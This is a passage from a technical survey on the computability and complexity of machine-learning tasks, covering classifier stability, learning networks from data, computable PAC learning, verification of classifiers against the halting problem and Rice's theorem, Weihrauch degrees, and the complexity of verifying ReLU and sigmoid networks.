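Crook and colleagues illustrate both notions with a support vector machine that draws a line between grey and red dots in the plane. Adding one grey dot at (18, 0) moves the line considerably. They try possible positions for the extra dot, recompute the line each time, and colour each point of the plane according to whether its classification ever changes.

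A second picture counts only extra dots more than 5 units away from each point. More of the plane is now stable. For example, some points directly above (10, 0) and (20, 0) are dense but not robust. The steepest lines arise when the extra dot lies near (15, 0), which is within 5 units of points low in the picture but not of points near the top, so these lines now affect only the upper part. A program produced the pictures by trying individual positions, so they illustrate the definitions but prove nothing about the positions in between.

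Crook and colleagues relate this instability to underspecification, where the training data do not single out one model among several that fit about equally well. On their account, a failure of robustness is tied to these alternatives, and whether we blame the learner or the data is a matter of perspective.

If adding one example changes the label a learner gives an input, the original data did not firmly settle that label for that learner. But a label can be stable even if the data did not settle it. For example, a learner that ignores its data and always answers 0 is robust and dense everywhere. Two stable learners can also disagree about the same input, which tests of one learner at a time will not reveal. Detecting underspecification in general would require comparing several learners, or several settings of one.

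### Recovering a network from its data

Stability does not show whether training finds the right model. Boche and colleagues study this question in a setting that favours the learner. The data come from a neural network, and the learner knows its number of layers and neurons. The learner receives n exact input–output pairs and must return weights that compute the same function. The outputs are real numbers, so the non-computability of classification is not a factor.

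They prove that for every computable learner there is a network it cannot recover from any n examples, however favourably they are chosen. The theorem holds for all common activation functions and for networks with at least one hidden layer and at least three neurons in the first hidden layer.

The published proof has a gap. It compares what the learner returns for two networks with nearly equal outputs, using the same inputs for both. But the claim allows different inputs for each network, and the learner could identify the network from the choice of inputs alone.

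A different argument works for learners that accept arbitrary real data. Consider networks with one input, three hidden neurons and the activation max(0, x). For large m, such a network can compute a spike of height 1 somewhere in [0, 1]:

m · max(0, x − a) − 2m · max(0, x − a − 1/m) + m · max(0, x − a − 2/m)

This function rises from 0 to 1 with slope m, falls back to 0 with slope −m, and is 0 everywhere else. All examples drawn from it on [0, 1] consist of numbers between 0 and 1. Lists of n such examples form a compact set, and a continuous function on a compact set is bounded. So the learner's weights never exceed some number M on these lists. Three hidden neurons with weights up to M produce a slope of at most 3M². If m is larger than 3M², the learner cannot return the right function, whatever the examples.

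Boche and colleagues state the theorem for learners that only have to handle computable numbers. The argument does not apply to these learners, because a continuous function on the computable numbers in [0, 1] can be unbounded.

The obstacle seems to matter little in practice, because the spikes are extremely narrow and require enormous weights. A user who knows a bound on the true network's weights can exclude the spikes.

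Boche and colleagues also prove that a simple search succeeds if the learner may make an error of up to ε on the training examples. The machine goes through the networks with rational weights one by one, computes their outputs on the training inputs, and stops at the first network for which it confirms that every error is below ε. The search always ends because networks with rational weights come arbitrarily close to the true one.

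The result of the search can depend on the approximations the machine receives, as with a soft comparison. Boche and colleagues call the search a computable function, but it does not meet Crook and colleagues' definition of a learner, which requires a single classifier for each list of examples. This dependence doesn't matter if any network that meets the error bound is acceptable.

The guarantee covers only the training inputs, a more serious limit that Boche and colleagues point out themselves. A program could look up those outputs without any network. To extend the guarantee to other inputs, they assume a known bound on the weights, which limits how fast the outputs can change. For example, if no weight exceeds 10 in the one-input networks above, their slopes are at most 300. If the returned network satisfies the same bound and is within 0.05 of the true one at a training input, it is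 within 0.1 at every input up to 1/12,000 away. About 6,000 evenly spaced examples therefore guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on all of [0, 1]. The number of examples needed for such a grid grows exponentially with the number of input variables, so this method is impractical for pictures.

If all weights and data are whole numbers, the machine can compare outputs exactly. It can then always find a network that fits the training examples perfectly, provided that the activation function is computable on whole numbers. Boche and colleagues also prove that some learner recovers every such network exactly from a suitable list of examples. This result is weaker than the reverse of their negative theorem, because a suitable list can simply encode the answer. For example, a learner could number all networks of the given shape and read the right network's number off the first training input.

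These results assume that a network of the given shape produced the data. For arbitrary data, the natural aim is to minimize the training error. Boche and colleagues cite earlier work showing that no algorithm gets close to the optimum on all datasets, even for simple networks.

### Probably approximately correct learning

Learning theorists usually require less than exact recovery. The standard notion is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It starts with a hypothesis class, a set of functions that each label every input 0 or 1. The learner receives examples drawn at random from an unknown distribution and returns a function from the class.

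A class is PAC learnable if, for some learner, we can fix in advance how many examples are enough for any required accuracy and confidence, whatever the distribution. For an accuracy of 0.05 and a confidence of 99%, for example, the learner must succeed on at least 99% of random samples of that size. It succeeds if the function it returns mislabels new inputs from the same distribution at most 5 percentage points more often than the best function in the class does.

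A class is PAC learnable exactly when its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite, and any learner that minimises the number of errors on the training data then succeeds. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the functions on the real line that are 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0.

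In this theory a learner can be any function, computable or not. In 2020, a group including Sushant Agarwal and Shai Ben-David asked what changes if the learner has to be an algorithm, with no limit on its running time, and found a class that is PAC learnable but has no computable learner. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor describe this class in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024), using a numbering of all proofs and all formulas of arithmetic. Whenever proof i proves formula j, the class contains the function that labels the numbers 2i and 2j + 1 with 1 and all other numbers with 0. Each function labels only two numbers with 1, so the VC dimension is at most 2.

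No algorithm learns this class, because we could use one to decide whether any given formula of arithmetic is provable, and that problem is undecidable. Given a long enough list of copies of the example (2j + 1, 1), the learner would have to return a function that labels the example correctly if the class contains one. The class contains such a function exactly when formula j has a proof. We could therefore find out whether formula j is provable by checking the label that the returned function gives to 2j + 1.

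The argument assumes proper learning, in which the learner must return a function from the class. An improper learner may return other functions, so an algorithm can learn this class by choosing among all functions that assign the label 1 to at most two inputs. In general, an algorithm can learn a class improperly exactly when, for some number d, a program can take any d + 1 inputs and output a labelling of them that no function in the class produces. For thresholds, d is 1 and the program labels the left input 1 and the right input 0. Some PAC learnable classes have no such program, so no algorithm can learn them, even improperly.

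Proper learning requires an algorithm that can find a function in the class with the fewest training errors, or close to the fewest, where the excess as a fraction of the examples goes to zero as the data grow. If a program must also compute how many examples are enough, the algorithm must find an exact minimum. PAC learnability therefore splits into four different notions once computability is required.

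Akbari and Harrison-Trainor ask whether this matters for learning ordinary classes. The class built from proofs depends on an arbitrary numbering of formulas. They prove that a natural PAC learnable class has a proper computable learner if a program can list its functions, or if the class contains the limits of all its convergent sequences.

They use oracles, which are black boxes that answer questions no program can answer, to make "natural" precise. They argue that if a statement about programs is natural, its truth should not change when all the programs in it can consult the same oracle. They prove that the failure disappears for all sufficiently powerful oracles. This is good evidence that familiar classes avoid the failure, but it does not replace a proof for a particular class. They also construct natural classes, outside these two conditions, that are PAC learnable but have no computable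 learner, though few people would want to learn these classes.

Their inputs are whole numbers. Ackerman, Asilis and colleagues (2021), in *On Computable Learning of Continuous Features*, extend the theory to computable metric spaces such as the real line. They give conditions under which a program can minimise the training error, and describe a PAC learnable class for which no proper computable learner has a computable bound on the number of examples it needs. They require a computable function to always return a value eventually, and contrast this with the value ⊥ of Crook and colleagues. Neither theory replaces the other, because PAC learning limits a classifier's average error but not where the errors occur, while robustPoint and SprsOrDns examine a single input without comparing its label with the truth.

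### Why no algorithm can decide what is learnable

Matthias Caro proved in 2023 that no program can take a description of an arbitrary hypothesis class and determine whether the class is learnable.

A program that decided whether a class of functions is learnable would solve the halting problem. For any program p, a second program can list a class of functions on the whole numbers in stages. At stage n, it checks whether p has halted within n steps. If p has not halted, it adds every function that uses the label 1 only on numbers from 0 to n. If p has halted, it stops. If p halts, then, the class is finite, so its VC dimension is finite and it is learnable. If p never halts, functions in the class label any finite set of numbers in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not learnable.

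The same construction produces classes whose learnability the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle. If p searches for a contradiction in those axioms, the resulting class is unlearnable exactly when the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this strength cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the class is unlearnable. For a specific class such as the thresholds on the real line, a two-line proof by hand settles the question.

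## What cannot be computed, and why

Crook and colleagues call their assumptions "reasonable (and necessary)". They write that dropping an assumption, or requiring a procedure to return more information, will generally make a task non-computable, but they leave the counterexamples to future work. Suitable counterexamples are short, and most encode the halting problem in a classifier or a region.

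### Regions without compactness or overtness

Let the inputs be the natural numbers, and let p be any program. Define f(n) = 0 if p has not halted within n steps, and f(n) = 1 if it has. A machine can compute f(n) by running p for n steps, so f is a classifier that labels every input. It labels every number 0 exactly when p never halts. A procedure that could always confirm "every number has label 0" when this is true would therefore confirm non-halting for every program that never halts, and no procedure can do that. So forallValue, the task of confirming that a whole region has one label, cannot be computed on the set of all natural numbers, which is not compact. The set is overt, so existsValue can still search it for the label 1.

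The same thing happens with real numbers. Given a positive number x, a classifier can pick a whole number N above x and run p for N steps. If p has not halted by then, the classifier prints 0. If p halted at step m, the classifier compares x with m and prints 0 if x is smaller and 1 if x is larger. Again, every positive number has label 0 exactly when p never halts. Applying this classifier to 1/x moves the example to the interval (0, 1], so the region can be bounded.

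Adding the endpoint 0 makes the interval compact and removes the counterexample. At 0, the program gives no answer because it never finds a whole number above 1/x. The claim "every point of [0, 1] has label 0" is therefore false whatever p does, so forallValue correctly never confirms it.

Overtness is needed because a machine that receives a region only as a compact set cannot always confirm that some point of the region has a given label. Let the region be {0, 1} if p never halts and {0} if it does. A name of a compact set only has to let the machine confirm that the region lies in an open set U whenever it does. The machine can do this by confirming that 0 is in U and then waiting until either 1 turns out to be in U or p halts. Now let a classifier give the input 0 the label 0 and the input 1 the label 1. Some point of the region has label 1 exactly when p never halts, which no procedure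 can confirm in general from this name.

Such regions can arise when a user describes the permitted inputs by an equation. Let c be the number from Rice's example in the first section, which is 2⁻ᵏ if p halts at step k and 0 if p never halts. The equation min(x, |x − 1| + c) = 0 always has the solution x = 0 in [0, 2], and it has a second solution, x = 1, only if c = 0. A machine can compute the solution set of an equation like this as a compact set, but in general not as an overt one.

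In both examples, the correct answer for any single program p is fixed, so a trivial procedure could print it. The counterexamples rule out only a general procedure that works for every p, which verification requires.

As an earlier section noted, the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" require exactly compact and overt information. The verification tasks need the same information, because any open set U defines a classifier that labels the points of U with 0 and gives no answer elsewhere. For this classifier, forallValue confirms that a region lies in U, and existsValue confirms that the region meets U.

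The other tasks cannot be computed for similar reasons. For locallyConstant, take the natural numbers with distance 1 between any two different numbers. The closed ball of radius 2 around 0 then contains every number, so confirming that f is constant on it means confirming that p never halts. For robustPoint, take a learner that labels every input 1 if p halts within n steps for some number n among the training inputs, and labels every input 0 otherwise. If the only training example is (0, 0), the learner's labels stay the same under every possible addition to the training data exactly when p never halts.

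The Hausdorff condition, which requires any two different inputs to lie in disjoint open sets, is also justified by a theorem in the preprint by Crook and colleagues. They prove that a space with a countable base of open sets is Hausdorff exactly when, for any two different inputs, some computable classifier labels one 0 and the other 1. Without the condition, such a space contains two different inputs that no classifier can tell apart by their labels.

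### Demanding more than a one-sided answer

The test constantValue checks whether a classifier gives a single label to a whole region, and it sometimes never returns. No procedure can identify every case in which it will never return. To see why, let a classifier give every point of [0, 1] the label 0, but only once a program p halts. On this region, constantValue returns 1 if p halts and never returns otherwise. A procedure that identified every such case would therefore detect every program that never halts, which is impossible.

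Ordinary models raise the same difficulty. For a support vector machine and a region with only one point, giving the third reply would require confirming that the point lies exactly on the hyperplane, and therefore that two real numbers are equal. Exit flags, described earlier, also fail when they have to give a verdict on every input.

No general procedure can compute the safe radius itself, rather than lower bounds for it. Suppose a classifier on the real line gives label 0 to all y with |y| < 1 and label 1 to all y with |y| > 2. If p halts, it also gives label 0 to the remaining points with |y| < 2. The safe radius around 0 is then 2 if p halts and 1 if it does not, so a procedure that computed it with an error below 0.5 would solve the halting problem. The unsafe radius is 2 in both cases, so no procedure can decide whether the two radii are equal either.

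We now change the classifier so that, when p halts, label 1 extends inwards to all y with |y| > 1. The safe radius is 1 whether or not p halts, but the unsafe radius is 1 if p halts and 2 otherwise. A machine can find upper bounds for the unsafe radius, but it cannot in general determine how close they are to the true value.

### Rice's theorem and the properties one can confirm

Another theorem of Rice's, published in 1953, concerns the functions that programs compute, including functions that give no value on some inputs. If some of these functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide from a program's code whether its function has the property. This may seem to rule out verification altogether.

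To prove this, suppose first that the function that is undefined on every input lacks the property, and let q be a program whose function has it. For any program p, we can write a program r that first runs p and, if p halts, behaves like q. The function r computes has the property exactly when p halts, so deciding the property would solve the halting problem. If the function that is undefined on every input has the property, the same argument applies to the negation of the property.

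Computable classifiers on the natural numbers are functions of this kind, so even whether a classifier gives the input 5 the label 3 is undecidable. The verification tasks remain computable because they do not decide such questions. A machine can run the classifier on 5 and confirm the label 3 if the classifier outputs it. Similarly, fixedValue confirms either "every point has this label" or "some point has a different label" when one of them holds, but in some cases neither does.

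The Rice–Shapiro theorem describes exactly which properties a machine can confirm from a program's code, called semidecidable properties. A property is semidecidable if and only if a program can list finite tables of inputs and their labels such that a classifier has the property exactly when it matches every entry in at least one table.

| Property of a classifier on the natural numbers | Can a machine confirm it? | Tables |
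|---|---|---|
| Some input has label 3 | yes | one table for each input |
| All inputs from 1 to 1,000 have label 3 | yes | one table with 1,000 entries |
| All inputs have label 3 | no | no finite table is enough |
| No input has label 3 | no | more labels can destroy the property |
| The input 5 gets no answer | no | more labels can destroy the property |

Two arguments explain the negative entries. First, suppose f has the property but g does not, where g agrees with f wherever f gives an output and also gives outputs on further inputs. A program can then run f on its input alongside p, and switch to g if p halts. This program computes f if p never halts and g if p does, so confirming that it has the property would confirm that p never halts. Second, suppose f has the property but no finite part of f does. A program can then, on input n, run p for n steps, print f(n) if p has not halted,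 and otherwise run forever. This program computes f if p never halts and only a finite part of f if p does, so the same conclusion follows. This is the earlier counterexample for regions that are not compact, with ⊥ in place of label 1.

For classifiers on n-dimensional space, closed boxes replace single inputs. A machine confirms a property using only finitely many facts of the form "every point in this box has label 3".

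Natural safety requirements often claim that a label never occurs on a region, and no general procedure can confirm such a claim from the labels alone. An example is "The system never reports a green light when the light is red". An engineer can instead prove the stronger claim that every picture in the region gets the label "red", but only if the classifier gives an answer for every picture in the region.

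Access to a network's scores can help. If the score for "green" stays strictly below the threshold on a compact region, a machine can confirm this and so establish that the label never occurs there. Restricting the type of model can also help. Rice's theorem concerns procedures that must handle every program, so it does not apply directly to a restricted class of models unless those models can imitate any program, as some networks can when applied repeatedly.

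### Producing the adversarial example

A report that an adversarial example exists is more useful if it includes the example. An engineer can inspect it, check it on the real system and perhaps add it to the training data.

When the region is a ball in a computable metric space, locallyConstant returns 0 after finding two points of the sequence a₀, a₁, … that lie in the ball and have different labels, and it can always print both. In the space of pictures, these points have rational pixel values, so a user can write them down exactly. If the region is all rotations of a photograph between 0 and 10 degrees, the machine can search rational angles and print the angle at which the label changes.

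An overt set in general comes without such a sequence of points. Its name only lets a machine confirm that an open set meets it. Still, the machine can find a point with label n if the space is complete, meaning that every sequence of points that get closer and closer together converges to a point of the space. The machine first searches for a small ball that meets the region and lies, together with its edge, among the inputs with label n. Inside that ball it finds another, at most half as large, that also meets the region, and so on. The centres converge to a point with label n, which lies in the region or, if the region lacks some of its limit points, possibly on its edge. With enough steps, the machine can compute this point to any required accuracy.

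Completeness matters because the balls could otherwise shrink toward a point missing from the space, such as √2 if the space contained only the rational numbers. *Overt choice*, a 2020 paper by Matthew de Brecht, Arno Pauly and Matthias Schröder, studies in which spaces a machine can always find a point of a non-empty overt set.

The machine may find different adversarial examples depending on the approximations it receives, which is harmless because any adversarial example will do. The same dependence would be a problem for labels, and the preprint by Crook and colleagues considers two ways to repair a program that gives different labels for different names of the same input. The first lets the program answer only if all names of the input lead to the same label. A machine can do this if it can obtain the set of all names of a point as a compact set, and some choice of names makes this possible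 exactly when the space has a computable metric. The second extends a label found for one name to all names, but when two names lead to different labels, no computable rule can choose between them.

A machine can show an engineer a wrong label, but it cannot always find a point on the classifier's boundary, where the classifier gives no answer, even when such a point must exist. Let e be a small real number, and let g be the function on [0, 1] that rises linearly from −1 at 0 to e at 1/3, stays at e until 2/3, and then rises linearly to 1 at 1. The classifier gives label 0 where g is negative, label 1 where g is positive, and no answer where g is zero. If e is positive, the only unanswered input is below 1/3, and if e is negative, it is above 2/3. Suppose a machine reads better and better approximations of e and must print a number within 1/12 of an unanswered input. If every approximation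 is zero, the machine must still print its number after reading finitely many of them. At that point e could be slightly positive, which requires a number below 5/12, or slightly negative, which requires one above 7/12. No number meets both requirements, so whatever the machine prints is wrong for some value of e that fits the approximations it has read.

### Measuring how non-computable a task is

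Some of these tasks are further from being computable than others. Weihrauch reducibility, which Klaus Weihrauch introduced in the 1980s, is a way to compare them. A task F is reducible to a task G if two programs, K and H, can solve F using a black box for G. K turns the input of F into an input for G, the black box solves G once, and H computes the answer to F from the black box's answer and the original input. Two tasks have the same strength if each is reducible to the other. *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis* (Brattka, Gherardi and Pauly, 2021) introduces the subject and surveys the problems that researchers have classified this way.

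A common point of comparison for uncomputable tasks is the limited principle of omniscience (LPO), the task of deciding whether an infinite sequence of zeros and ones contains only zeros. No machine can do this, for the same reason that no machine can decide whether a real number is zero.

Deciding which of the three outcomes of constantValue holds is exactly as hard as LPO. To reduce this task to LPO, let K run constantValue and write a 0 after every step without a result, and a 1 once a result appears. If the black box finds that the sequence contains only zeros, the outcome is "no answer". Otherwise H runs constantValue again, which is now certain to halt, and prints the result. To reduce LPO to this task, take any sequence of zeros and ones, and let a classifier give every point of [0, 1] the label 0 as soon as a 1 appears in the sequence. The outcome is 1 if the sequence contains a 1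 and "no answer" if it does not. The same translations work for fixedValue and locallyConstant, and similar ones work for robustPoint and SprsOrDns.

In the first of these reductions, H has to use the original input, because the black box's two possible outputs can't distinguish three possible outcomes. In a strong Weihrauch reduction, H can't use the original input. Ackerman and colleagues use strong reducibility to bound how non-computable it is to minimise the training error for certain hypothesis classes.

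Crook states that the earlier task of fitting a line by least squares also has the strength of LPO. To decide whether a sequence contains a 1, let t = 2⁻ᵏ if the first 1 is at position k, and let t = 0 if there is no 1. Then fit a line to the points (0, 0) and (t, √t). If there is a 1, the slope is 1/√t = 2ᵏᐟ², so an upper bound for the slope gives an upper bound for k. A machine can then decide whether there is a 1 by checking the sequence up to that bound. Conversely, a machine with access to LPO can decide whether all the data have the same x-coordinate. If they do, a horizontal line through the average of the y-coordinates is a best fit, and if they don't, the usual formula works.

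Computing the safe radius is harder. Even if the radius is known to be finite, computing it is exactly as hard as answering infinitely many LPO questions in parallel. With those answers, a machine can find out for every rational number q whether a lower bound above q will ever appear, and this determines the radius. For the converse, take infinitely many sequences, and let bᵢ be 1 if sequence i contains a 1 and 0 if not. Let t = 1 + b₁/4 + b₂/16 + b₃/64 + …. Reading the sequences gives a machine better and better lower bounds for t, so it can compute a classifier that gives label 0 to all y with |y| < t and no answer elsewhere. The safe radius around 0 is t. If b₁ = 1, then t is at least 1.25, and if b₁ = 0, it is at most about 1.083, so a good enough approximation of t determines b₁. Better approximations determine the remaining bᵢ one by one.

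The strength of a task also indicates which relaxed forms of computation would solve it. According to Crook's thesis, identifying these forms is the purpose of "Exploring the Non-Computability of Machine Learning Classifiers", an extended abstract with Morgan, Pauly and Roggenbach. The programme of the 2023 conference Computability in Europe lists a talk by Crook with this title, but dblp's contents list for the proceedings, *19th CiE 2023*, does not include the abstract.

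One such relaxation lets the machine revise its verdict. For LPO, it can first report "only zeros" and change this once if a 1 appears. Likewise, it can report "no answer" for constantValue until a result arrives. The final verdict is always correct, but if it is "no answer", the user never learns that it is final.

Random choices do not help. Suppose a randomised machine reads only zeros and, with probability above 1/2, reports "only zeros" within its first m entries. If a 1 appears later in the sequence, the machine makes the same report with the same probability, and is wrong. By contrast, Crook proves that randomised algorithms can find Nash equilibria of games with real-valued payoffs, although no ordinary algorithm can. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.)

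### Whether a better procedure could answer more often

If a procedure sometimes gives no answer, a better one might answer in those cases. Crook and colleagues suggest that Eike Neumann's notion of a maximal partial algorithm could be used to prove that their procedures are optimal. A partial algorithm for a yes-or-no question may run forever, but any answer it gives must be correct. It is maximal if no other partial algorithm answers on an input where it does not.

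For example, a correct algorithm for testing whether a real number x is at least 0 can answer "yes" when x > 0 and "no" when x < 0, but it cannot answer when x = 0. The true answer there is "yes", but an algorithm that gave it would also answer "yes" for some negative numbers. In general, a correct algorithm can answer only where the true answer stays the same for all sufficiently similar inputs, so one that answers on all of those inputs is maximal. Neumann found maximal algorithms for questions about sequences in which each term is a fixed combination of earlier ones, such as whether the sequence ever reaches zero.

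fixedValue checks whether a classifier f gives every point of a compact region A the label ℓ. In n-dimensional space, it answers whenever any correct procedure could. Suppose it gives no answer. Then some point of A gets no label and no point of A gets a label other than ℓ, so the true answer is "no". But a machine can read only finitely much of the name of f before it answers, and that part shows only that f has certain labels on finitely many closed boxes. The boxes with labels other than ℓ do not meet A, so some other classifier has the same labels on all these boxes and gives ℓ to the whole of A. A machine that answered "no" for f would also answer "no" for this classifier, and would be wrong. The same argument works for constantValue, and for locallyConstant in n-dimensional space.

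Asking instead whether any point of A has a label other than ℓ does not help. When fixedValue gives no answer, the true answer to this question is "no", but another classifier with the same labels on the known boxes could give such a label close to an unanswered point, so a machine cannot safely answer this question either.

A maximal procedure may still leave many questions unanswered. For a support vector machine and a labelled input, locallyConstant fails to give an answer only when the radius is exactly the distance from the input to the hyperplane. For the earlier example network with threshold 0.9 and input 3, it gives no answer for any radius from about 0.803 to 5.197.

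The optimality proof also assumes that the name of a classifier gives the machine only labels. If the machine also receives the network's scores, it can do better in this example. With radius 2, the ball around 3 contains the input 1, where the higher of the two scores is about 0.731. The machine can confirm that this score is below 0.9, so it can correctly report that the classifier leaves at least one point of the ball unlabeled.

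## Definite answers: restricting the model or allowing a tolerance

The procedures of Crook and colleagues can run forever because they accept every computable classifier and receive real numbers only as approximations. Two approaches always give a definite answer. The first fixes the type of model and the language for stating properties, and requires exactly known weights. The second allows almost any model but tolerates a small error in the answer.

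### Networks made of linear pieces

Suppose a network has rational weights and uses the activation function max(0, x), called ReLU (rectified linear unit). If linear inequalities describe both the permitted inputs and the required outputs, an algorithm can always decide whether some permitted input breaks the requirement. For example, the permitted inputs could be all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1, and the requirement could be that the score for the digit 3 is at least as high as every other score.

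It does this by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU node is either on, when it outputs its input unchanged, or off, when it outputs 0. Once we fix which nodes are on, every output is a linear function of the inputs, and the condition for each node to be on or off is a linear inequality. An input that breaks the requirement is then a solution of finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients, and linear programming determines whether one exists. A network with h ReLU nodes has at most 2ʰ patterns of on and off, so the algorithm can try them all.

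For example, let y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) for x in [−1, 3]. Three of the four patterns occur:

| First node | Second node | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | y = 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 1 | y = x |
| on | on | 1 to 3 | y = x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| off | on | none, since x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 conflict | – |

To check the claim "y ≤ 1", the algorithm searches each pattern for an input with y > 1. It finds none, so the claim holds. To check "y < 1", it searches for an input with y ≥ 1 and finds x = 1, so the claim fails.

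A procedure that receives only approximations of the weights could not settle either claim. If the second node computed max(0, x − 1.001) instead, y would reach 1.001 and "y ≤ 1" would be false. The case-splitting algorithm can distinguish these two networks because it receives 1 and 1.001 as exact fractions. The network also runs for a fixed number of steps, so unlike the classifiers in the previous section, it cannot encode the halting problem.

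The method also applies to models other than networks. A decision tree compares single inputs with thresholds, which gives linear inequalities. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares squared distances, and the difference |x − a|² − |x − b|² is linear in x because the quadratic terms cancel.

### The cost of exact answers

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It belongs to co-NP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. A complete problem for one of these classes is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

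For ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input leads to a permitted output. A certificate lists which nodes are on and which are off, which reduces the problem to solving a set of linear inequalities. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs flaws in both halves of the original proof and shows that the problem stays NP-hard even if all weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. The number of ReLU nodes makes the problem hard, and Sälzer and Lange consider it unlikely that a practically relevant class of networks avoids this hardness. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends membership in NP to networks with any piecewise linear activation functions.

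*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves hardness by turning logical formulas into networks. The construction uses the function y from the example above, which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, replaces smaller numbers with 0 and replaces larger ones with 1. The logical problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all n clauses of a formula, where a typical clause is "a or not b or c". For each variable, the network applies y to one input to get a number u between 0 and 1. It then computes 2 · max(0, u − 1/2) for the variable and 2 · max(0, 1/2 − u) for its negation, so at most one of the two is positive. For each clause, it adds the values of the three terms and caps the sum at 1. The output is the total of these capped sums.

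If some choice of truth values satisfies the formula, setting u to 1 for true variables and 0 for false ones gives an output of n. If none does, every input leaves at least one clause at 0, so the output is at most n − 1. Deciding whether the output ever exceeds n − 1/2 therefore solves the puzzle.

The following results hold for ReLU networks when distance means the greatest difference in any coordinate.

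| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does some permitted input give a permitted output? | NP-complete |
| Does every permitted input give a permitted output? | co-NP-complete |
| Does a given label have the highest score throughout a ball? | co-NP-complete |
| Do all outputs in a ball stay within δ of the output at its centre? | co-NP-complete |
| Do the outputs change by at most L times the distance from the centre? | co-NP-complete |
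| Do two networks compute the same function? | co-NP-complete |
| Is there no smaller network that computes the same function? | one level above NP and co-NP, or easier |

Wurm's proof for the question about L has a gap, because the sum in a clause can rise too quickly. For example, no choice satisfies all eight possible clauses over three variables. With these clauses, the output near the point where every u is 1/2 can rise 24 times as fast as the distance, but the proof requires at most 15 times. The proof can be repaired by using the largest of the three values in each clause instead of their sum, because the output then rises at most 14 times as fast as the distance.

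Without ReLU nodes, the network is a single linear function, and all the questions in the table except the last take only polynomial time.

### Real arithmetic and the exponential function

Describing a Euclidean ball requires squared terms, so linear programming no longer applies. Alfred Tarski's 1948 decision procedure for real arithmetic still applies, because it decides every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, the logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is".

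The procedure removes the quantifiers one at a time. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² ≥ 4c, which does not contain x. When all quantifiers are gone, only comparisons between known numbers remain. The procedure works in any ordered field where every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. Such fields are called real closed fields. The real numbers are one example, and the same statements are true in all of them.

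Tarski's procedure can therefore decide questions about ReLU networks and Euclidean balls, and about networks with polynomial activation functions. But Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) note in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that the worst-case time for removing quantifiers can grow doubly exponentially, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, even for linear statements.

Many networks use the sigmoid function σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which Tarski's language cannot express. If we add the exponential function to the language, we can replace y = σ(x) with (eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ, so a decision procedure for the larger language would also verify sigmoid networks. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such a procedure exists.

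In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that verification of certain neural networks is decidable if and only if real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable. These networks can use four activation functions: ReLU, the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent, and NLReLU, defined as ln(max(0, x) + 1).

The harder direction recovers multiplication and exponentials from the activation functions. For x between 0 and 1, the logarithms cancel to leave

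σ⁻¹(x) − 2 · tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

For larger x, ln x is NLReLU(x − 1). With logarithms, c = a · b for positive numbers can be written as ln c = ln a + ln b, which needs only addition. A theorem of Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie then reduces all of arithmetic with exponentials to statements that a network can express.

This proof needs NLReLU, which Isac and colleagues acknowledge is less common than the other three functions. For networks with only sigmoids, it shows that a positive answer to Tarski's question would be enough, but not that it is necessary. For training, *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem with sigmoids alone is exactly as hard as deciding statements that contain exponentials and whose only quantifier is "there is". It also proves that training with sine activations is undecidable. The zeros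 of sine mark out the whole numbers, so statements with sines can express arbitrary equations in whole numbers.

Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that Tarski's question has a positive answer if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture applies to numbers z₁, …, zₙ whose rational multiples add up to zero only when all the coefficients are zero. For such numbers, the conjecture is that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients relates some group of at least n of the 2n numbers made up of z₁, …, zₙ and their exponentials. For 1 and e, for example, this would mean that no such equation relates e and eᵉ.

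A decision procedure needs a conjecture like this because it must recognise when an expression with exponentials is exactly zero, and an approximation can show only that it is nonzero. The conjecture implies that any exact zero has an algebraic reason, which a systematic search can find. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, November 2026) still described the decidability of exact verification for smooth activation functions as resting on "contested hypotheses".

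### Networks applied repeatedly

Even ReLU networks lose their decidability if they run repeatedly on their own output. A network that steers a vehicle works roughly like this, since each action changes the situation it has to respond to next. Bournez and colleagues study networks with four inputs, four outputs and no more than four nodes in any layer. They ask whether the repeated network, started somewhere in one region, ever reaches another. The answer depends on the limit on the number of repetitions:

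- If the limit is written as a row of strokes, so that 1,000 repetitions take 1,000 symbols, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the limit is written in binary, so that a short input can allow exponentially many repetitions, the problem is complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP with exponential time.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, even from a single known starting point.

The proof builds a network that simulates a given Turing machine. The network stores the tape symbols as base-4 digits of a real number, with 1 for the symbol 0 and 3 for the symbol 1. For example, the symbols 0, 1 become 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. The network reads the first symbol by checking whether the number is at most 1/2 or at least 3/4. It then multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit it has read, which gives 1.75 − 1 = 0.75, the code for the remaining symbol 1. Binary digits would not work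 because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, and a continuous function cannot jump between the two readings.

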